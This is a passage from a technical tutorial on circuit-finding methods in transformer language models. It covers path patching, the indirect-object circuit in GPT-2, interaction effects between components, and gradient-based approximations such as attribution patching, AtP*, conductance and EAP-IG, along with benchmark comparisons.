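where $\delta$ measures how different two outputs are, for example by their absolute difference. The average runs over pairs of inputs from the dataset. Dividing by the average total effect (ATE), which is the AUE when every path carries the counterfactual, gives

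$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{AUE}(H)}{\mathrm{ATE}(H)}.$$

Suppose we claim that only the two paths through $f_1$ matter in the small network. We set $x_0$ and $x_1$ to 0, and the output falls from 12 to 9. The unexplained effect is 3 out of a total effect of 12, so the proportion explained is 75%. If we instead claim that only the path through $f_0$ into $f_1$ matters, the output is 4 and the proportion explained is 33%.

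The proportion explained can be negative. If one path adds 10 to the output and another subtracts 9, the total effect is 1. Keeping only the first path then leaves an unexplained effect of 9, so the proportion explained is $-800\%$.

It can also overstate how good a hypothesis is. Researchers often include the loss in the graph, so that they need to explain only the probability of the correct answer. If the network is usually right and confident, giving it the wrong input produces a very large loss, and even a poor hypothesis looks good by comparison. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest comparing the hypothesis's loss instead with the loss from a guess that gives every answer the same probability.

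### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers, each made of 12 attention heads. A head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a query at the current token and a key at each earlier token, and gives more attention to tokens whose keys better match the query. The information it moves from each token is called the value. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) between the attention layers process each token separately.

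In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how this model completes text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences of this type. To make each counterfactual, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, which keeps the grammar but leaves no single right answer.

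Their version of path patching measures the effect of a sender head on a receiver, which is either the final output or the query, key or value of another head:

1. Save the activations for both sentences.
2. Run the original sentence with the sender's output patched and every other head's output frozen at its original value. Recompute the MLPs, and save what reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original sentence once more, replacing only the receiver's value with the saved one, and compute everything after it as usual.

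Freezing the other heads blocks any route from sender to receiver that passes through a third head. With $f_0$ as the sender and $f_1$ as the receiver in the small network, this procedure also gives 4. In GPT-2, though, one test usually covers several paths, because the effect can pass through any MLPs between sender and receiver and then follow every route from the receiver to the output.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They first found three heads whose direct routes to the output mattered most. These heads, which they call name movers, attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Patching routes into the name movers' queries then revealed four earlier heads that keep the name movers from attending to "John". Those four depend on heads that detect that "John" has appeared twice.

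The final circuit, the part of the graph responsible for the task, has 26 heads in seven groups. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with random names. The circuit kept 87% of the average logit difference.

Removing all three name movers from the full model reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying. Patching heads one at a time can therefore make a backup head look unimportant.

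A stricter test removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the effects. The effects were similar for random sets of heads and for whole groups, but a search for sets that would make them differ found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

A simpler circuit that omits the backup heads and two heads that work against the right answer came within 0.1 of the full model's average, compared with a gap of 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. Ranking the circuits by this score alone would have favoured the simpler one, even though it leaves out heads the model can use.

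There is good evidence that the broad mechanism isn't specific to one model and task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, also found it in the larger GPT-2 Medium. They then traced how that model answers questions about the colours of objects, and found that 25 of the 32 most important heads were the same as in the indirect-object task. They raised accuracy on the colour questions from 49.6% to 93.7% by adjusting four heads to act as they do in the indirect-object task. This supports the explanation more strongly than a patching score does, because they used the circuit to predict the effect of a change.

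Finding the main heads no longer takes much computation. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes recovering them with activation patching in about seven minutes on a CPU. It calls head 7 in layer 10 a backup head, while Wang and colleagues classed it among the heads that work against the right answer. They also found that its effect turned positive once the name movers were removed, so both labels have some basis.

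### Refining an explanation of induction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a complete set of paths at once. They studied induction, in which a language model repeats a sequence from earlier in its input. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan" with high probability.

The standard explanation involves two attention heads. At each token, a previous-token head in an early layer records which token came before. In a later layer, an induction head's query at the second "N" matches the key at "athan", the token that followed the first "N", so the induction head attends to "athan" and copies it.

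One study used a small model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. It contained one previous-token head and two induction heads. The first hypothesis allowed only three kinds of route into the induction heads: the current token directly to the query, the copied token directly to the value, and the previous-token head to the key. Every other route into the induction heads carried values from an unrelated passage.

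A score of 0% here means that the hypothesis does no better than patching everything that passes through the two induction heads, which changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average. The scores therefore measure how much of those heads' contribution the hypothesis explains, not how much of the whole model it explains.

| Hypothesis | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 28.2% |
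| Also allow a token's own information to pass through first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Also allow matches on up to three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Also allow one head to copy tokens merely because they appeared before | 73.5% |

The value, query and key parts of the standard explanation scored 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3% when tested separately. Several first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, so information about that token reaches the induction heads through them as well as directly. The first change to the explanation included these indirect paths, which raised the value part's score to 86.2% but barely changed the key part's. This suggested that the keys depended on information from further back.

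The last change came from looking at individual tokens. One test passage mentioned the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. The original model wrongly predicted "Folk" after the second "Newport", and the patched model did better because it was worse at induction. But the patched model also did worse on names that had appeared earlier, even where no sequence was repeating. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that one of the two induction heads also makes some tokens more likely simply because they have appeared before, which they call parroting.

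A comparison of two kinds of token supports this. Before the hypothesis allowed for parroting, the unexplained effect was 24% of the baseline on tokens where induction helps, and 54% on less common tokens that had appeared earlier in the passage. The final hypothesis is more complicated than the two-head explanation and still leaves about a quarter of the effect unexplained.

### Choosing the counterfactual

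The counterfactual input determines what a patching experiment can detect, much as the baseline does for feature scores. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed this with prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N ranges from 0 to 100. GPT-2 usually completes the range with a larger number, as in "20-30".

The researchers tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, one at a time. In one experiment, they replaced the values along each head's paths with values from a prompt with a different number. In another, they used values from a prompt with random noise added. The noise made more heads look important, and the difference was clear for heads 5.6 and 6.1 (head 6 in layer 5 and head 1 in layer 6, counting from zero).

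| Source of the substituted values | Number follows: head 5.6 | Number follows: head 6.1 | Number follows: all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitution | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Prompt with noise | 82.5% | 83.9% | 26.9% |
| Prompt with another number | 88.0% | 88.3% | 88.1% |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspect that these two heads help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. Substituting values from a different number preserves that information, but noise can destroy it. When all the heads carried values from a different number, the model was as likely as before to write a number, but it gave very different probabilities to the possible continuations.

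The number counterfactual is therefore suitable for studying which heads use the size of N, but not for studying how the model recognises numbers at all. It also keeps the activations closer to those the network normally produces. However, nobody can be certain which experiment describes the network better without knowing the true mechanism.

### Enough paths, but perhaps not all of them

A low unexplained effect shows that the chosen paths are enough to produce the behaviour on the tested dataset, but not that they are the only paths involved. Suppose a network outputs the majority vote of five identical components. Any three of them are enough to determine the output, so ten different sets of three would each have an unexplained effect of zero, even though the network uses all five.

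Patching the votes one at a time, by contrast, makes each component look irrelevant, because changing a single vote never changes the majority. Anyone searching for a circuit should therefore test components both separately and together.

Real networks can also have several circuits that perform about equally well. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) reports a circuit in GPT-2 small that completed documentation for Python code better than the one found by path patching, although it contained only 72% of that circuit's heads.

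Errors can also cancel across examples. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 on each of two sentences, while the circuit has 0 on one and 6 on the other. Both average 3, so comparing averages makes the circuit look perfect. The AUE measures the size of the gap on each sentence before averaging, which gives an error of 3. The 87% figure for the indirect-object circuit comes from comparing averages, so it could hide such errors.

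Cancellation is sometimes useful. When asked which of two animals is bigger, a model may favour the more common name. If the dataset also asks which animal is smaller, this habit helps on some questions and hurts on others. Averaging can then cancel its effect for a researcher interested only in how the model stores facts about animals. In most other cases, measuring the gap on each example is safer, though even the AUE can be low when a few rare inputs have large errors.

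A hypothesis that works on one dataset can fail on another. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to design passages in which both names appear twice, for instance by adding "Mary had a good day" just before John gives something away. GPT-2 small rated the wrong name more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. The researchers could predict that repeated names would cause errors, but heads in the circuit also attended to the second "Mary", a behavior their original analysis didn't cover.

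### Uses and faster versions in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still mostly use the sender-and-receiver form of path patching from 2022. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to rank the connections between pairs of heads already known to matter. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) separately tests routes into a head's values and routes into its queries. The 38 heads it identifies, out of 672, had an accuracy of 0.89 on 300 new examples, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads.

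Such scores can partly reflect a stopping rule. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes a circuit of 33 heads in Gemma-2-2B that wasn't faithful enough. The researchers added heads until the circuit reached 90% of the model's performance, which took 41. They checked their findings on this small model because patching Llama-3.1-70B would have taken too much computation.

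Freezing some heads and patching random ones as a control can also show that a route is less specific than it seems. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines cases in which a suggested answer changed a model's choice. Patching three "reader" heads, which attend to the suggestion, reversed 17 of 76 such changes. Patching three random heads from nearby layers reversed 10, but freezing certain later "writer" heads reduced that to 3. The route through the writer heads therefore also carries the effects of other heads.

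Some newer models need more precise patches because several attention heads share the same keys. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies a vision-language model in which four heads share each set of keys, so changing the keys would affect all four. To patch one head, the paper recomputes that head's attention using keys from another input and leaves the other three unchanged. It selects heads on one set of examples, chooses how many to patch on a second, and tests the result once on a third, which guards against picking heads that did well by chance.

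The main obstacle is computation, since every new receiver requires another search over the earlier heads. Andersen and colleagues reduce this by first discarding heads that look irrelevant. They score each head in two ways, one based on its weights and activations and the other on how much its activations differ between reference and counterfactual inputs. They then run path patching only on the heads that either score selects.

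This removed 56% of heads on average and reduced computation by 60% to 93%, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The resulting circuits restored 70% of the original logit difference on average, compared with 76% for ordinary path patching. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Large, the faster method found fewer than half of the heads that ordinary path patching found, and the share restored fell from 93% to 68%. The faster method looks most useful for a first search, followed by a fuller test if the missing heads would matter.

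Other methods avoid substitution during the search, either by estimating its effect from gradients or by calculating contributions directly. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) takes the second approach, splitting each activation into a part that comes from a chosen component and a remainder. The paper reports that this cuts the search from hours to seconds and recovers circuits that people had found by hand, with an average AUC of 0.97. This is a useful check on speed and on agreement with earlier work, but one of those earlier circuits, the indirect-object circuit, failed the strictest test in the study that proposed it.

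## Interactions between computational paths, and integrated gradients inside the network

Path patching doesn't satisfy completeness, because the effects of single paths don't always add up to the total change in output. The small network $G$ outputs 12, or 0 with counterfactual values on every path, but its four single-path drops add up to 16. Starting with counterfactual values on every path and restoring each path on its own raises the output by 4, 1, 2 and 1, a total of 8.

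Both totals are wrong by 4, and one term explains why. The component $f_1$ squares the sum of what its two routes deliver, which is 2 from $f_0$ and 1 straight from the input:

$$(2 + 1)^2 = 2^2 + 1^2 + 2 \times 2 \times 1 = 4 + 1 + 4.$$

The last 4 appears only when both routes carry their reference values. Patching either route removes it, so patching attributes it to both routes, but restoring only one route does not bring it back, so restoring attributes it to neither. This 4 is an interaction, the part of an effect that appears only when two or more causes change together.

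Interactions can also shift the totals in the opposite direction. Suppose the output is $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, with both features at 1 on the reference input and 0 on the counterfactual. Either feature alone produces the full output, so patching one at a time changes nothing and the effects add up to 0. Restoring one at a time gives each feature an effect of 1, for a total of 2.

### A component and the routes around it

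Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, apply this comparison to activation patching in language models. Write $Y(a)$ for the output on the reference input $a$, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ for the output on $a$ when component $M$ has its value from the counterfactual input $a'$. They define three quantities:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \mathrm{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a'), \qquad \mathrm{INT} = \mathrm{NIE} - \mathrm{PIE}.$$

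The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the drop in output from patching the component. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the rise in output from restoring the component in a counterfactual run. For $f_0$, patching lowers the output from 12 to 2, so the NIE is 10. Restoring the component's value of 2 while the input stays at 0 gives $2^2 + 2 = 6$, so the PIE is 6. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, which is 4.

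Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that researchers have measured the NIE when they wanted the PIE, the effect through the component alone. Every component in a transformer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, so information can always travel around the component. Later operations then combine the component's output with the information that went around it.

The interaction is real, but calling one of the measures "pure" is partly a convention. If we swap the labels on the two inputs, the NIE and the PIE swap places and change sign. Pearl's original definition of the natural indirect effect matches what the paper calls the PIE, according to a footnote in the paper. The PIE measures a component's effect when everything else comes from the counterfactual sentence, which is no more natural a background than the reference sentence.

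The paper's formula for the interaction is more useful. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output when we switch inputs, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that goes around it. If the later computation is smooth, then

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^\top\, \bar H\, \delta_B,$$

where $\bar H$ is an average of the second derivatives of the output with respect to the residual stream. In the small network, the computation after $f_0$ is $u^2 + u$, whose second derivative is 2. The changes are 2 and 1, so the interaction is $2 \times 2 \times 1 = 4$, as before.

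Interactions therefore tend to be small when the two inputs are similar, and they vanish when the later computation is linear. To see how much interactions matter in practice, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by NIE and by PIE. On the indirect-object task, the rankings correlated at 0.919 when the counterfactual sentence swapped the two names, but only at 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15 when the counterfactual used unrelated names.

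Patching with a similar counterfactual can miss parts of the circuit. When the names are swapped, none of the circuit's four induction heads ranks in the top 26, although one ranks second when the names are unrelated. The swapped sentence still repeats a name, so patching with it barely disturbs the heads that detect repetition.

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers that a tool called Tracr compiles from ordinary programs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found no measurable interaction in 99 of 129 such programs, so a method could do well on these models and still fail on a trained one.

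### Patching several components together

Their main theorem covers a set $C$ of components. If $Y(C)$ is the output on the reference input with every component in $C$ patched, then

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \mathrm{NIE}(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} \mathrm{xINT}(T).$$

The second sum adds one cross-interaction for every group of two or more components. For a pair, it is

$$\mathrm{xINT}(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) - Y(A, B) - Y(\emptyset).$$

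The same identity holds for paths. The cross-interaction between the two routes into $f_1$ is $4 + 7 - 3 - 12 = -4$. All other groups of paths in the small network have a cross-interaction of 0, so the total is $16 - 4 = 12$.

The theorem is true by definition, because the cross-interaction of each group is defined as whatever the smaller groups leave unexplained. It holds for any function and does not indicate how large the terms are. A complete account of a circuit of 26 heads would have to cover more than 67 million groups of two or more heads.

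A cross-interaction is negative when removing either component makes the other matter less, as with two links in a chain, and positive when it makes the other matter more, as with two components that can do the same job.

The interaction terms are large in GPT-2 small. Across 1,000 pairs of indirect-object sentences, patching the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the average logit difference by 4.75, while patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Patching only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44, so these heads help the model while the circuit is intact. Once the circuit has been patched, they push the model towards the wrong name, and patching them too raises the logit difference by 1.08.

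### Components that take over from others

The two rankings differ most on the name movers, the heads that copy the right answer to the output. Restoring head 9.9 raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head, but patching it lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranks it twelfth. Four of the backup heads rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE.

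Ranking by PIE misses other heads. Patching induction head 5.5 lowers the metric by 1.082, but restoring it raises the metric by only 0.020. The head helps detect the repeated name, and a counterfactual sentence with three different names has no repetition. Using either ranking alone will therefore miss heads that the model uses.

To find which heads substitute for the name movers, Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched all three name movers first and then measured the effects of the other heads. The effect of head 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 changed from hurting the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. But for three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, the effect changed by at most 0.02, even though their negative single-head interactions had suggested that they were substitutes.

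MLPs can also compensate for one another. In a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a year so that it falls after a given one, removing one early MLP lowered performance by 0.374 and removing the next lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the two separate drops.

Single neurons provide similar evidence. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) compared each neuron's direct effect on the output of Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model, with its total effect. The direct effect was 5 times the total for one neuron and 12 times for another, so later layers must have cancelled most of it. These two neurons were among the worst failures of an approximation the researchers were testing, so they don't show how common such cancellation is.

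Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction as a diagnostic. Subtracting it would leave the PIE, which has its own blind spots. Measuring the interaction requires a patched run in each direction. If the NIE and PIE are close, a component's score depends little on whether the rest of the network runs on the reference or the counterfactual input.

A head with a small overall interaction can still have larger interactions with particular groups of heads, because these can offset each other. Head 10.2, for example, had an interaction of only $-0.07$ with the rest of the model taken together, but its cross-interaction with the name movers was 0.26. The paper acknowledges that only an exhaustive search would account for all such interactions, and suggests grouping heads with similar functions to make the search smaller.

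### One gradient in place of many patches

Even measuring components one at a time can require too much computation. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each activation takes a separate run.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects from one gradient. It multiplies the change in a component's activation by the slope of the loss at the reference input:

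$$\big(n(x_c) - n(x_r)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial L(x_r)}{\partial n}.$$

Here $n$ is the component's activation, $x_r$ is the reference input and $x_c$ is the counterfactual. The calculation needs a forward pass on each input and one backward pass, regardless of the number of components. Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for connections, multiplying the change in the sender's output by the slope at the receiver's input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between heads, MLPs, the input and the output, so EAP saves a lot of computation compared with patching each one separately.

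One-gradient estimates have the same weakness as raw gradients of input features, which is that the slope at one point may poorly predict the effect of a large change. In the small network, we can compare one-gradient estimates at each of the two inputs with exact patching and with an integral along the straight line between the inputs.

| Calculation | Through $f_0$ into $f_1$ | Straight into $f_1$ | Through $f_0$ to the output | Input to output | Sum |
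|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch one path | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| Restore one path | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Gradient at the reference | 12 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 21 |
| Gradient at the counterfactual | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Integral between the two | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

At the reference, the square inside $f_1$ is at its steepest, so the gradient overestimates the effect of both routes into it. At the counterfactual, the square is flat, so the gradient along both routes is zero. The integral averages the slopes as all four copies of the input move together, which satisfies completeness and splits the interaction of 4 equally between the two routes. In this example, each route's score is also the average of its patching and restoring effects, but that isn't true for every function.

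Integration can detect substitutes that exact patching does not. For $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, patching one feature has no effect and the gradient at the reference is 0, but the integral gives each feature $1/2$.

### The two corrections in AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues kept the single gradient but corrected two cases where it makes an important component look irrelevant. They called this method AtP\*.

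One situation is saturated attention. A head uses a softmax to turn query-key match scores into attention weights, and the softmax flattens out when one token gets nearly all the attention. Suppose a token's weight is the sigmoid of its match score, and patching lowers the score from 10 to 0. The weight falls from almost 1 to 0.5. But the slope at 10 is only about 0.000045, so the gradient estimate of the fall is less than 0.0005, over a thousand times too small.

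AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, then multiplies the change in those weights by the gradient with respect to them. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

The other situation is cancellation between a neuron's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a neuron changes the loss by 10 directly and by $-9$ through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, a tenth of the right answer. GradDrop, the second correction, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When it blocks a layer responsible for the cancellation, the neuron's large direct effect shows up in the estimate. This takes one extra backward pass per layer, or about half that if some computation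 is reused.

AtP\* doesn't interpolate inputs or activations, and it doesn't satisfy completeness. It discards the signs of the estimates because it is designed to produce a shortlist that a researcher then checks by exact patching.

Kramár and colleagues counted how many forward passes each method needed to find and verify the components with the largest effects in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching needed fewer than the alternatives they tried, such as patching random subsets or fixed blocks of components, and AtP\* generally improved on it. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellations differ from prompt to prompt.

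They also offer a check for missed components. It patches random subsets of the components outside the shortlist and compares the subsets that include a given component with those that don't. This gives a statistical upper bound on the component's effect, but the bound assumes that effects roughly add up, so strong interactions can make it unreliable. The whole procedure also aims to measure the effect of patching one component alone, so even a perfect version would underrate a head like 9.9, which has a much smaller effect when patched than when restored.

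### Conductance

In 2018, Kedar Dhamdhere and two of the inventors of IG proposed conductance, which extends IG to components inside a network. It moves the input along the usual straight line from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ and follows what happens to a component's activation $y$:

$$\mathrm{Cond}(y) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\, \frac{dy}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

The first factor is the slope of the output with respect to the component, and the second is how fast the component changes at that point on the path. The chain rule splits $dy/d\alpha$ into a part for each input feature, so a user can also see how much of a feature's IG score passes through the component.

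In the small network, with the counterfactual as the baseline, $f_0$ has a conductance of 8 and $f_1$ has 9. Each conductance is the sum of the table's scores for the paths through that component. The two add up to 17 instead of 12 because the path through both components is counted twice. Completeness holds for a group of components if every path goes through exactly one of them. For example, $f_0$ gets 8 and the input's paths around it get 4, which add up to 12.

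Conductance needs about one gradient per interpolation step, as IG does, and the same passes can score every component. Conductance interpolates inputs, so the activations follow whatever curve the network produces.

### Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combine EAP with an average over points between the two inputs. For a connection from sender $u$ to receiver $v$, their EAP-IG score is

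$$(z_u' - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\big)}{\partial v},$$

where $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are the sender's outputs on the reference and counterfactual inputs, $s$ and $s'$ are the embeddings of those inputs, and the slope is the one at the receiver's input. They use five steps, so the method takes about five times as long as EAP.

EAP-IG resembles conductance but doesn't satisfy completeness in general. It averages the slopes evenly and multiplies by the sender's total change, whereas conductance weights each slope by how fast the sender is changing at that point. Suppose a component computes $u = x^2$, the output is $u^2$, and $x$ goes from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to $u$ is $2\alpha^2$, which averages $2/3$, so EAP-IG gives $u$ a score of $2/3$. Conductance gives it 1, the full change in the output. In the small network, $f_0$ is linear,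 so the two methods give the same scores.

With so few steps, the choice of points also matters. For the path through $f_0$ into $f_1$, the exact integral is 6. The formula with five steps gives 7.2, while five steps that include the counterfactual end and leave out the reference would give 4.8. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that in one benchmark's version of EAP-IG, a single step uses the gradient at the counterfactual input, whereas plain EAP uses the gradient at the reference.

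Samuel Marks and colleagues developed another variant in work on sparse feature circuits. They use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once, and they score those features instead of whole heads. Their method interpolates the activations of one part of the network in a straight line between their two values while the input stays at the reference.

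For $f_0$, this gives 10, exactly the effect of patching it. The scores of the features inside one component therefore add up to the effect of patching that component, apart from numerical error. But scores for separate components double count effects, as patching does, so they don't add up to the change in the network's output. This method also takes more computation, because every layer needs its own set of steps.

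| Method | What it interpolates | Approximate cost | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, EAP | Nothing | Two forward passes and one backward pass | No |
| AtP\* | Nothing | The same, plus under two forward passes and up to one backward pass per layer | No |
| Conductance | Inputs | One gradient per step | Yes, if the components intercept every route once |
| EAP-IG | Inputs | One gradient per step | Not in general |
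| Activation version of EAP-IG | Activations | One gradient per step for each layer | Only within the part being moved |

### What the extra gradients buy

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six simple language tasks in GPT-2 small. They used each method's scores to select circuits of different sizes. For each circuit, they replaced the value of every connection outside it with its counterfactual value and measured how much of the model's performance remained.

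EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task. On a scale where 1 is full performance, the gap was about 0.1 for small circuits in the task about years, and at least 0.2 when the model had to name a country from its capital. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were useless below 1,000 connections. Many of the connections EAP chose came from heads that received no information, so pruning removed its circuits of 100 and 200 connections entirely.

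On the indirect-object task, exact patching quickly passed 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off around 0.6. This task is known for its backup heads, so EAP-IG's success on the simple $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ example doesn't guarantee success on a real network.

EAP-IG's scores correlated with patching effects at above 0.8 on every task, always higher than EAP's, although its errors weren't consistently smaller. It also agreed more closely with patching than EAP did on roughly the 50 most important connections, which may be enough, since most connections hardly matter.

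Averaging gradients also lets EAP-IG use some measures that EAP can't. A common measure of a patch's effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities move from their original values. At the reference input the probabilities haven't changed, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is 0. EAP therefore gives every connection a score of 0, while EAP-IG can use the gradients at the points in between.

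The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods on larger models. It measures how closely circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the connections reproduce the full model's behaviour. The average gap, called the circuit–model distance (CMD), is 0 for a perfect method. The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit, for which a higher score is better. The averages in the last column cover all 11 combinations of task and model in the published results.

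| Method | Known circuit (AUC) | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.724 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run | Not available |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.075 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.068 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.095 |

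Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with interpolated inputs performs best overall. On CMD, its lead over plain EAP is small and comes entirely from the indirect-object task on Qwen-2.5. Without that setting, EAP is slightly ahead, averaging 0.068 to EAP-IG's 0.073. EAP-IG also does best on a second measure, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), which is higher for circuits that perform the task better, even if they outperform the full model.

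Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5 and on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, because it is slow, and that the effects of patching connections separately may not predict the effect of patching many together. The second reason fits the results on interactions. But uniform gradient sampling, which considers many connections at once by learning which ones to keep, didn't come first either. It scored 0.03 on the indirect-object task with Qwen-2.5 and 0.20 on multiple-choice questions, where EAP scored 0.07.

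The CMD also gives little weight to small circuits. It averages over the proportion of connections kept, so circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections account for only a tenth of the score. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1% to 2% of the connections, which are easier for a person to study. That could explain why EAP looks much worse in their tests than in the benchmark.

The benchmark tested sparse autoencoders in a separate track, which measures whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the answer to a question. More interpretable features don't necessarily make a variable easier to locate. With Gemma-2 on the easier science questions, swapping selected neurons between two runs produced the predicted answer 82% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 70% for selected autoencoder features. In two-digit addition, the two were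 almost equal.

### Later rivals

Newer methods change the gradient or combine several sets of scores. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* replaces IG directly with a method that changes how the backward pass treats parts of the network, and reports good results on the benchmark for connections between components. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a competition using the same benchmark, combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose effects were unstable.

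The contextual decomposition of Hsu and colleagues uses no gradients. It splits each activation into a relevant part $\beta$, which comes from the chosen component, and a remainder $\gamma$. At each operation, only terms that depend solely on $\beta$ stay in the relevant part. Under that rule, the square in $f_1$ becomes

$$(\beta + \gamma)^2 = \beta^2 + (2\beta\gamma + \gamma^2),$$

and the interaction $2\beta\gamma$ goes to the remainder. For the route from $f_0$, $\beta$ is 2 and the relevant part is 4, the same as the effect of restoring that route alone. Hsu and colleagues describe their equations as free of approximation, but the equations still have to assign the interaction somewhere, and a rule that always puts it in the remainder could miss heads that matter only in combination.

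Hsu and colleagues judged their circuits partly by their overlap with circuits found by hand, which Hanna and colleagues advise against. In Hanna and colleagues' tests, the circuit for naming a word's category and the circuit for matching capitals to countries had 58% of their combined components in common. The category circuit kept 0.61 of performance on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit kept only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it couldn't have predicted this difference. Hsu and colleagues also report that their circuits reproduced the full model's performance with fewer components than circuits found by the methods they compared against.

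*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a method that learns its scores, and reports first place for connections on the benchmark's public leaderboard, with an average of 5.6. This is presumably CPR, since a lower CMD is better. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so an average of 5.6 would mean that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. That would be impressive for finding components that help with a task, but such circuits would describe the whole model poorly, because it also contains components that work against the right answer.
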